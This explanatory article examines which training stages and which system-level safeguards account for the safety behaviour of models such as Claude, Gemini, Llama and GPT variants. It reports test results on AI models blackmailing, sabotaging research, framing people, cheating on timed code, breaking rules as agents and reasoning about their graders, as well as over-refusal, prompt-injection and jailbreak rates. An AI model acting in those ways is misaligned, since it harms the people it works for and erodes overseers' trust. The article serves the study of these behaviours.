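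In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused the behaviour in Claude 4. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded it, other training had spilled over into it, or safety training had not covered such situations. They now think the third explanation is largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's alignment data was standard chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. The researchers suggest that in situations outside that data, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

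The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the name Claude. Better data also reduced the problem, and further RL didn't bring it back, which counts against the idea that RL was causing it. But a fix can work without showing what caused the problem, and the researchers claim only that the gap was "largely responsible".

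They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
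| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

For the first dataset, the researchers used about 10,000 transcripts and had a language model remove any in which the assistant gave in to the temptation to misbehave. Every remaining example showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the tests, yet the rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in such settings.

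The researchers wanted answers that included reasons, so they added instructions when generating the data, such as one saying that the model was deeply opposed to deception. They deleted these instructions before training. OpenAI uses the same technique in deliberative alignment. Here, though, the reasons were in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

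The result from the advice dataset is the most striking because the dataset looks so unlike the tests. In the dataset, the user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice in an ordinary chat. In Anthropic's published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, says the decision belongs with the grid's operators and leadership, and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in control.

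This 3-million-token dataset matched one 28 times larger. In the last step of production, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The sentence "we fine-tuned on demonstrations of ethical behaviour" in a card would have been true of both the dataset that left the rate at 15% and those that cut it to about 1%.

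### Documents about the constitution

The researchers also used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about its constitution, and the researchers added stories about AIs that behave well. The texts contained no instructions to follow, and few were about blackmail or similar tests.

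Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they come from the blackmail test alone and because the researchers started from a pretrained model and trained it on the documents, then on only a small amount of general chat data.

Models that recalled the constitution's contents better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. Models learned the contents better from documents than from chats in which they answered questions about them. The researchers attribute this to models learning facts mainly from pretraining text and learning from chats how to use them. The learning was still incomplete, because models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

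Li and colleagues show that earlier training on documents can change the effect of demonstrations. They trained two copies of a small open-weight model on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

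They then compared methods on the test with the email agent. The baseline imitated the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, without its RL stage.

| Model | No additional training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage may not last at larger scales. When Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on much more data, demonstrations with reasoning caught up with the other method, and both brought misalignment close to zero.

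OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another copy on texts in which AIs choose the misaligned action. After both had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, they behaved about equally well in most realistic chat tests and in the agent tests overall. On one test, the copy trained on misaligned behaviour did better.

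The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. OpenAI's texts described AIs in fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's also explained a specific constitution. OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents, whereas Anthropic's and Li's models also learned from chat examples. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3 Flash fall in between. Training on documents improved the model's results on most safety tests and often added to the effect of demonstrations, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which damaged its other abilities. A disclosure that a company trained a model on "documents about aligned AI" is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

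### What changed in the production models

The percentages from *Teaching Claude Why* describe experimental models. Kutasov and colleagues also report what Anthropic did for the models it released:

- **Claude 4:** almost all of the alignment data was chat-based, without tool use.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5:** Anthropic trained these models on dilemmas similar to the tests. It has done this for no other released model. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that data it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.
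- **Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, up to May 2026:** Anthropic combined documents about the constitution, high-quality demonstrations of answers that follow it, and a more varied set of RL tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests.

Anthropic varied the RL tasks by adding tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to existing chats about harmful requests, though the model never needed the tools. In an experiment, adding such tasks still produced a small but significant improvement on the dilemma tests, which again suggests that chat data alone had been too narrow. Anthropic also improved its data and rewards in other ways at the same time, so the score for Opus 4.5 doesn't measure the effect of these methods alone.

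Anthropic's short descriptions of its training showed none of this. They did not indicate that Claude 4's safety data lacked tool use, and they were identical for all three 4.5 models, even though Opus 4.5 was the first to receive the new combination. The wording switched to plain "post-training" five months after Opus 4.5's release, so using that switch to date the change in method would place it too late.

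A reader should therefore record both the format of the safety data and the situations it covered, such as chats, tool use or long autonomous tasks. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that it taught the model what common sense looks like in agentic settings, how to respond to signs of mental health problems and how to recognise prompt injection, but does not say whether it used comparisons, demonstrations or reasoning about a policy.

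## Which stage of training shaped the behaviour

Developers can put safety data into any stage of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. When a developer names only one stage or method, readers tend to attribute all of the model's behaviour to it. They can be wrong because the developer never used that method on that model, or because the behaviour came from an earlier stage.

### The text-davinci-002 mistake

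In November 2022 a writer who goes by janus published an essay about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI sold through its API. The essay's title, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally ended with "due to RLHF". Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on a few outputs and loses the variety of its training text.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time, often with a probability above 99% on each token. If janus changed an answer partway through, the model usually returned to almost the same ending. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

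RLHF seemed a natural explanation because a model can get the highest score in reinforcement learning by always giving the same top-scoring answer, whereas it gets the lowest loss in pretraining by matching the full range of text that could come next.

But several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologised for spreading the error and said nobody had objected during months of conversations with dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF".

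In its "Model index for researchers", OpenAI confirmed which method it had used. It has since withdrawn the index, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and a Chinese repost on cfanz.cn also covers the older models.

| Method | Models | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | davinci-instruct-beta | Fine-tuned on human demonstrations |
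| FeedME | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models | Fine-tuned on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 |
| PPO | text-davinci-003 | Used reinforcement learning against reward models fitted to human comparisons |

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". Labellers rated the overall quality of answers from existing models, and OpenAI trained the new model to imitate the answers that got top marks. OpenAI did not use a reward model or score the new model's own answers during training.

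FeedME would count as RLHF in the broad sense, because people judged a model's answers and OpenAI trained on the results. However, janus's explanation required the narrow sense, in which a model learns to maximise a reward.

### How OpenAI's documents invited the error

OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" for all three methods in the table. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the full pipeline with reinforcement learning and then says, "We call the resulting models InstructGPT." It mentions only in a footnote and in its description of the data that earlier InstructGPT models, available on OpenAI's interface, were trained with demonstrations alone.

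OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, calls RLHF the "core technique" for training InstructGPT models and says these models had become the default for customers. A footnote adds that customers received updated versions trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI said it would describe in a later publication.

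People were still arguing about this in February 2025, when a forum post titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accused the company of deceiving readers for ten months of 2022. One commenter replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, though it had done little to clear up an easy misreading. The poster asked for a single example of anyone who had read the announcement correctly at the time. "Lied" is too strong, since OpenAI disclosed in the footnote that the methods differed. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that left out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

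### What the correction changed

The observations about text-davinci-002 still held after the correction, but they now showed that a model trained with supervised fine-tuning can produce very narrow outputs. The essay also had examples that involved optimising against a reward model. In one, which janus had heard from Paul Christiano, OpenAI accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. But such cases come from excessive training, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary amount does.

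Other researchers at Conjecture, where janus had worked on the essay, later tried the prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF in the narrow sense. Its predecessor had strongly favoured 97 on the first random-number prompt, but the new model did not. Across several prompts, the pretrained model did not consistently give more varied answers than the tuned ones. The researchers suggested that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, could have limited the narrowing of outputs by keeping the model close to its starting point.

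The test also exposed a problem with the original comparison. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on code-davinci-002, a newer pretrained model than davinci. Some of the differences janus saw between text-davinci-002 and davinci could therefore have come from pretraining.

These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse, because the researchers tried only a few prompts and mostly measured the variety of single tokens. A reader who had generated many poems with both models found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive. Measuring single tokens can miss this kind of repetition, because a model may word a story in many different ways but always end it at a wedding.

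Even after the correction, people in later debates cited the essay as evidence of what RLHF does to a model, and others had to point out that its main subject was a model trained without RL. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF. One commenter made a related error by objecting that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT also had a newer pretrained model and a free chat interface, and text-davinci-002 already followed instructions well without RL.

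By then, better descriptions were available. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model, unlike its predecessor. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, described it as largely equivalent, though not identical, to the InstructGPT models in the published research.

### Who wrote the top-rated answers

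It is still unclear exactly which models wrote the answers used to train text-davinci-002, which labellers had rated 7 out of 7. When asked, Leike said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from models that had only been through pretraining. The repost of the index similarly describes FeedME as training on the best completions from all of OpenAI's models.

If some of the models that supplied the answers had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied behaviours that RLHF had produced in them, even though its own last training stage was supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI has not said how it trained those models, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

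The results for text-davinci-003 count somewhat against this, since it was trained with RLHF and didn't show the bias towards 97. But OpenAI released it after text-davinci-002, so the earlier model can't have been trained on its outputs. An older RLHF model may have behaved differently.

### Direct preference optimisation

People inferred from a name that text-davinci-002 was trained with reinforcement learning. Developers themselves disagree about whether "RLHF" is the right label for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model directly on preference pairs.

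Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same objective as RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. For any reward $r$, mathematicians already knew the form of the model that does best on this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ starts from the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and raises it more when the reward is higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but computing it is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer.

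The researchers rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices, uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels out. What remains is the DPO loss shown in the last section. It is the loss that OpenAI used to fit InstructGPT's reward model, except that this quantity takes the place of the reward model's score:

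$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training. DPO needs no separate reward model because it computes the score by comparing the chat model's probabilities with those of the reference model. It needs no sampling during training because both answers are already in the dataset, so the software only has to calculate the probability the model assigns to each.

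Each pair affects the model more when $\hat r$ ranks the answers wrongly. The pair's weight is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.88 if the rejected answer leads by 2.0, and 0.12 if the preferred answer leads by 2.0. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

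Whether DPO is a kind of RLHF depends on what "RLHF" refers to. Rafailov and colleagues call their method "RL-free" but stress that it optimises the same objective as RLHF. It also uses the same human comparisons and often comes at the same point in training, after supervised fine-tuning. Someone who uses "RLHF" to mean the stage where a model learns from preferences can therefore reasonably include DPO.

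Meta has described the training of its Llama 3.1 models in two different ways. In its model card, which Hugging Face reproduces on its *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page, Meta says that it used supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning with human feedback". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, says that Meta chose supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO over "more complex reinforcement learning algorithms". Meta had tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

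Outside writers have used "RLHF" in the narrow sense. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, contrasts Llama 3 with model families that "employ RLHF". *WildTrace* (2026) also separates the methods, listing supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main kinds of post-training.

The difference matters for explaining a model's behaviour. Someone who sees "RLHF" in the Llama card might suspect that the model learned to exploit a reward model by trying out answers during RL, but this could not have happened in the DPO stage. Earlier in training, Meta did use a reward model. It generated several answers to a prompt, scored them with the reward model and kept the best, a method called rejection sampling. Meta then fine-tuned Llama on the selected answers, so the reward model's errors could still have reached Llama through these supervised examples. *The Llama 3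 Herd of Models* calls this stage "supervised finetuning" but acknowledges that models wrote many of the target answers.

### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers in June 2026, presents evidence that Gemini's safe behaviour comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning (RL). Google does use RL on Gemini and lists RL from human and critic feedback among its safety mitigations, so a reader could easily assume that RL accounts for much of that behaviour.

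The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only. They fine-tuned both on Gemini's usual mixture of supervised examples, without the later stages, and compared them with the production models that Google had released. The tests covered five areas:

- **Breaking constraints:** whether the model, working as an agent, violates rules in order to reach a goal.
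- **Alignment dilemmas:** how often it makes the wrong choice in a difficult scenario, and how often it seems aware that it is in a test.
- **Refusals:** how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it answers harmful ones unsafely.
- **Cheating on code:** whether it cheats when asked to speed up a program that a fixed script will time.
- **Real prompts:** how often various unwanted behaviours appear in its answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers.

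The fine-tuned models and the production models scored very similarly across the tests, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. They warned against applying the result to other companies' models and said it might change in future versions of Gemini. Models did much of the grading, and the researchers expected many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts to be false positives.

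The result shows that a model can reach about the same scores without Gemini's RL, but RL may still have affected safety. It could have changed behaviour that the tests don't measure, or had effects that cancelled out. One commenter suggested that Google might be bad at safety RL. That would fit the data, so the result may not generalise to other labs. OpenAI, for example, saw its models reason more about their graders during RL, as described earlier.

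Other commenters questioned the design. One asked what the researchers counted as SFT, which could mean only training on fixed sets of examples from elsewhere, or any training in which the model learns to predict the tokens of a target answer. The broader meaning would include the technique used in deliberative alignment, in which answers are generated under special instructions and the model is then trained on them without those instructions. SFT could also pass on what a model had learned in RL, if that model produced the training examples.

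Another commenter asked how much of the behaviour comes from SFT and how much from pretraining. Separating the two would require scores for the pretrained models before fine-tuning, which the researchers didn't publish. A useful baseline would be awkward to produce, because pretrained models don't reliably answer questions, so low scores could reflect confusion as much as bad values. Without one, the evidence only shows the combined effect of both stages, so "SFT drives" in the title is too strong.

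Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up by the same team, partly addresses both questions. It examines unwanted traits in Gemini, including a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, a different model. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the answers.

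The trained model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the SFT answers, but mostly didn't with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Since the pretrained model was the same each time, the SFT answers caused the difference. For a third trait, expressing negative emotion when users repeatedly tell the model it is wrong, the choice of prompts seemed to matter more than who wrote the answers.

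Removing bad examples did little to prevent blackmail. The researchers identified 540 prompts on which one of the models had role-played. A model trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest blackmailed, while a model trained on the reverse mix did not. But deleting the 540 prompts from a dataset of Gemini answers had almost no effect, perhaps because the remaining answers carried enough of the same character. Blackmail increased even when the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts about harmful content, on which at least one model had refused, and Olmo's answers for everything else.

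This makes the doubt about text-davinci-002 more serious. Labellers had selected its training examples for quality, but a model can pick up traits from its teacher that no single example clearly shows. Google DeepMind notes that if a developer can instil a behaviour in a teacher model, for example through RL, the behaviour becomes easier to pass on to later models. A released model could then have learned a behaviour through SFT from a teacher that learned it through RL, so it could be correct to attribute the behaviour to both stages.

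Such chains are probably becoming more common. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a shift from the single InstructGPT pipeline of 2022 to recipes with many specialist models, several of which may teach the final one. Readers would learn little about where the final model's behaviour began from a description of its last training stage.

### Safety work before post-training

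Developers can also try to make a model safer before applying any of these methods, most simply by filtering the pretraining data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an early version by Ngo and colleagues (2021), who wrote trigger phrases and used a language model to remove documents likely to be followed by them. A model trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but was slightly worse at modelling language.

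The "conditional pre-training" in Google's list of mitigations also takes place during pre-training. The term usually means keeping undesirable text in the training data but labelling it, so that the model learns to distinguish it and the developer can later ask for desirable text.

Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. The developer continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents, and synthetic document fine-tuning often happens at this point. Companies draw the boundaries between stages in different places, and a "base model" may already have been through mid-training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* implies this when it says mid-training makes base models more flexible. A reader therefore can't assume that "post-training" in a card includes mid-training, or that a "pretrained" model in an experiment hasn't had it.

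One reason to intervene this early is the worry about self-fulfilling misalignment. Pretraining text contains many stories and discussions about AI systems that turn against people, and a model might learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models on synthetic documents. In multiple-choice questions, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned action about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for models trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

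OpenAI used the same documents in the March 2026 experiment described in the last section, which found little lasting benefit. The experiment also included a third model that had skipped mid-training. On the multiple-choice questions, which resembled the documents, the three models ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. In the chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the model, regardless of how the AIs in the stories behaved.

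During reinforcement learning, alignment also improved on every chat test except blackmail. OpenAI concluded that, outside situations close to the documents, more RL had a larger effect than the mid-training. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the stages after SFT changed little, but the two experiments started with differently trained models. Gemini had already been through its full supervised mixture, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so OpenAI's models may have had more room to improve. Which stage matters most can vary with the model, the behaviour and the training already done.

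OpenAI's result doesn't rule out other early interventions. The researchers used only one type of document and noted that more documents, different content or an earlier start might work better. In a 2026 forum exchange on the claim that *Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining*, one participant agreed that training data matters a lot for current systems, but thought post-training might be enough after fairly neutral pretraining. The experiments so far are compatible with that view.

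OpenAI has changed the pretraining data for a released model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the system card, reports changes aimed at better alignment, "spanning" the range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in RL. A reader who looked only at post-training would therefore miss some of these changes. "Spanning" suggests that OpenAI also changed the stages in between, but the company doesn't list those changes.

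OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. That figure reflects every difference between the two models. To find out how much the pretraining data contributed, OpenAI would have to train versions of Astra that differ only in that data. This would be very expensive at this scale, though smaller models could give a rough estimate. OpenAI changed both pretraining data and RL grading, and until it publishes such a comparison, there isn't enough evidence to credit either one with the improvement.

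## Which safety mitigations are training and which are not

Some protections are trained into a model, while others, called system-level safeguards, work outside its weights. Developers use "safety mitigations" and "safeguards" for both kinds, as Google does in its list for Gemini 3 Pro. A complete account of a model's training would therefore not fully explain how the product behaves.

### What the terms cover

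| Mitigation | What it does | Changes the weights? | Wording that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes text before the model trains on it | Yes, because the model learns from different text | "data cleaning and filtering", "deduplication" |
| Trained refusals | Teach the model to decline or redirect requests | Yes | "post-training", "harmlessness training", "model refusals" |
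| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | No | "system prompt", "developer prompt", "prompting mitigations" |
| Input and output classifiers | Check requests and answers, and can block them | No | "classifiers", "probe", "misuse monitor" |
| Fallback | Passes a flagged request to another model | No | "falls back to" |
| Access limits | Reserve some capabilities for approved users | Usually not | "trusted access", "vetted partners" |
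| Account enforcement | Restricts or bans users | No | "actor level enforcement", "suspend or ban" |
| Monitoring | Looks for harmful or unauthorised activity, and sometimes stops it | No | "monitoring", "offline detection" |

The entry for access limits is "usually not" because a developer can also give approved users a separately trained model.

Some words are used for both kinds of mitigation. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists "classification" among its methods for cleaning training data, where it means sorting text before the model learns from it, but the card also describes classifiers that check live requests. "Trained" is ambiguous too. To block harmful cybersecurity requests, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads Claude's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model,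 which Anthropic trained on examples of harmful exchanges. That training changed the separate model's weights, not Claude's.

### One set of weights, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software and Fable 5 to the general public. They have the same trained weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one of these classifiers goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model handled it. Anthropic's API for developers instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

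In cybersecurity tests on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no separate capability scores for Fable 5 on these tests. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, Opus 4.8 takes over, and they fire so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. The hacking ability is still in the weights, and approved users of Mythos 5 can use it, but someone who saw only Fable 5 might conclude that Anthropic had trained it to be bad at hacking or to refuse such work.

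System-level safeguards can also change much faster than a model. Within two days of release, Anthropic had changed its safeguard on frontier AI development to trigger fallback to an Opus model, a change that requires no new training of Claude.

A model described as "without safeguards" can still have had safety training. Anthropic found that, on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The extra classifiers cover only a few subjects, so they didn't measurably change the overall score. Almost all the harmless behaviour in this test came from the weights the two products share.

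Results from a "helpful-only" version show what a model does with less safety training. Anthropic used one to test whether Mythos 5 could run a simulated online campaign to discourage people from voting. The helpful-only version met 67.1% of the success criteria on average, while the fully trained model refused essentially from the start. Because this test was of the model itself, the difference is good evidence that harmlessness training had a large effect.

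### Self-harm conversations and the system prompt

Fable 5 also shows how much a system prompt can contribute. Anthropic ran longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another model playing the user, and counted those in which Claude responded appropriately throughout.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
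| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

Fable 5 had the best score in the table on claude.ai (96%), but its API score without a system prompt (58%) was lower than those of all three earlier models. The margins of error are wide, at 14 points for Fable 5's API score, so the apparent decline from Mythos Preview is uncertain. The gap between Fable 5's two scores is much too large to be noise, and its extra classifiers probably don't explain it, since they target other subjects.

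Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker in this area than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Before release, Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt to address the faults they found. The new prompt made some faults less common but had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic says the prompt largely dealt with the regressions and that the company is working on them in training for future models.

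The 96% figure therefore applies to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own app. A company that builds a counselling service on the API doesn't automatically get the claude.ai prompt, so 58% is the better starting estimate for its service. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards.

### Assigning a number to a layer

A safety score applies to a particular combination of weights, instructions and filters. Isolating the effect of one component requires two scores from the same test, with only that component changed. Anthropic published such scores in the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested three models in Claude Code, its coding tool, on 49 malicious requests, such as requests to help create malware. It then repeated the test with protective instructions in the system prompt and in the tool that reads files, and again after revising the system prompt.

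| Model | Refused without mitigations | With the earlier instructions | With the revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 96.7% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 70.0% | 77.1% | 79.9% |

Haiku 4.5's weights were the same in all three tests, so training alone can't account for the 99.2% refusal rate. Adding the instructions raised the rate by almost 30 percentage points. These mitigations were just text given to the model, but a reader who saw only "with mitigations" could easily assume they included a classifier.

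Haiku 4.5's 30-point gain depended on both its training and the revised instructions. Haiku 3.5 started at almost the same rate and received the same instructions, but gained only about 10 points. Haiku 4.5 presumably gained more because its training had made it better at following the instructions. Crediting training with 69 points and the instructions with the other 30 is therefore too simple.

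The instructions also made Haiku 4.5 less likely to help with permitted security requests. It helped with 88.9% of them without the instructions, 81.5% with the earlier version, and 87.7% with the revised one. Anthropic achieved the increase from 81.5% to 87.7% by editing the instructions, so it is not evidence of a change in training.

Comparing scores from different layers can make an improvement look like a decline. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests in a test without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% on the same test, but comparing the newer model's score with the 99.2% that Haiku 4.5 scored on a different test would make the newer model look much worse.

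A test described as "without safeguards" may still include a system prompt. In the same kind of test, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests, which Anthropic describes as a result without additional safeguards. However, Anthropic ran the test with Claude Code's standard system prompt, so the score includes any effect the prompt had.

Rankings can change as well. Anthropic measured how often prompt injections succeeded against models that were using a web browser:

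| Model, with reasoning on | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at the time | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the three models to attack without safeguards and the hardest with the safeguards then in use. The first column shows which model's training gave it the most resistance. The second was more useful for someone choosing a browser product in June 2026, because Anthropic was still planning to deploy the updated safeguards.

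### What the GPT-6 Astra scores measure

OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on the model "without system-level safeguards". OpenAI says it wanted to make sure the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. It also tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks without the production safeguards, and notes that this test measures only one layer of protection.

A jailbreak test of the model alone can't detect improvements in the protections around it. On one such test, a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57.0% of requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0% and Astra 91.5%. The score barely rose between the first two models, although OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its work for GPT-5.6 significantly strengthened the system-level protections, including new classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model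 itself, and the score rose by more than 30 points.

That rise probably exaggerates the difference in ordinary use, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI attributes the rise to its training for robustness, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Some other results in the card include more than the model:

- **Users under 18:** OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers on. Those protections include both trained behaviour and system-level limits, and the scores don't separate them.
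- **Biology requests:** SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse. SecureBio counted both blocked requests and answers in which the model itself declined to help, so the figure can't be assigned to either layer.
- **Approved cybersecurity users:** Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. OpenAI describes its access programmes as more permissive configurations, but doesn't say whether the weights are the same.

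The last pair of figures shows that a low completion rate does not always mean a lack of ability. Astra can do most of this work (92%), but a user without special access gets a completion rate of only 2.4%.

### Crediting the wrong layer

The more common mistake is to credit "safety training" with all of a product's protection. This is easy to do because users often can't tell a trained refusal from a blocked request. The mistake matters because system-level safeguards aren't part of the model's weights. If someone stole the weights of Mythos 5, Fable 5's classifiers would not protect against misuse of the stolen copy. Anthropic considers such theft a real risk and thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards.

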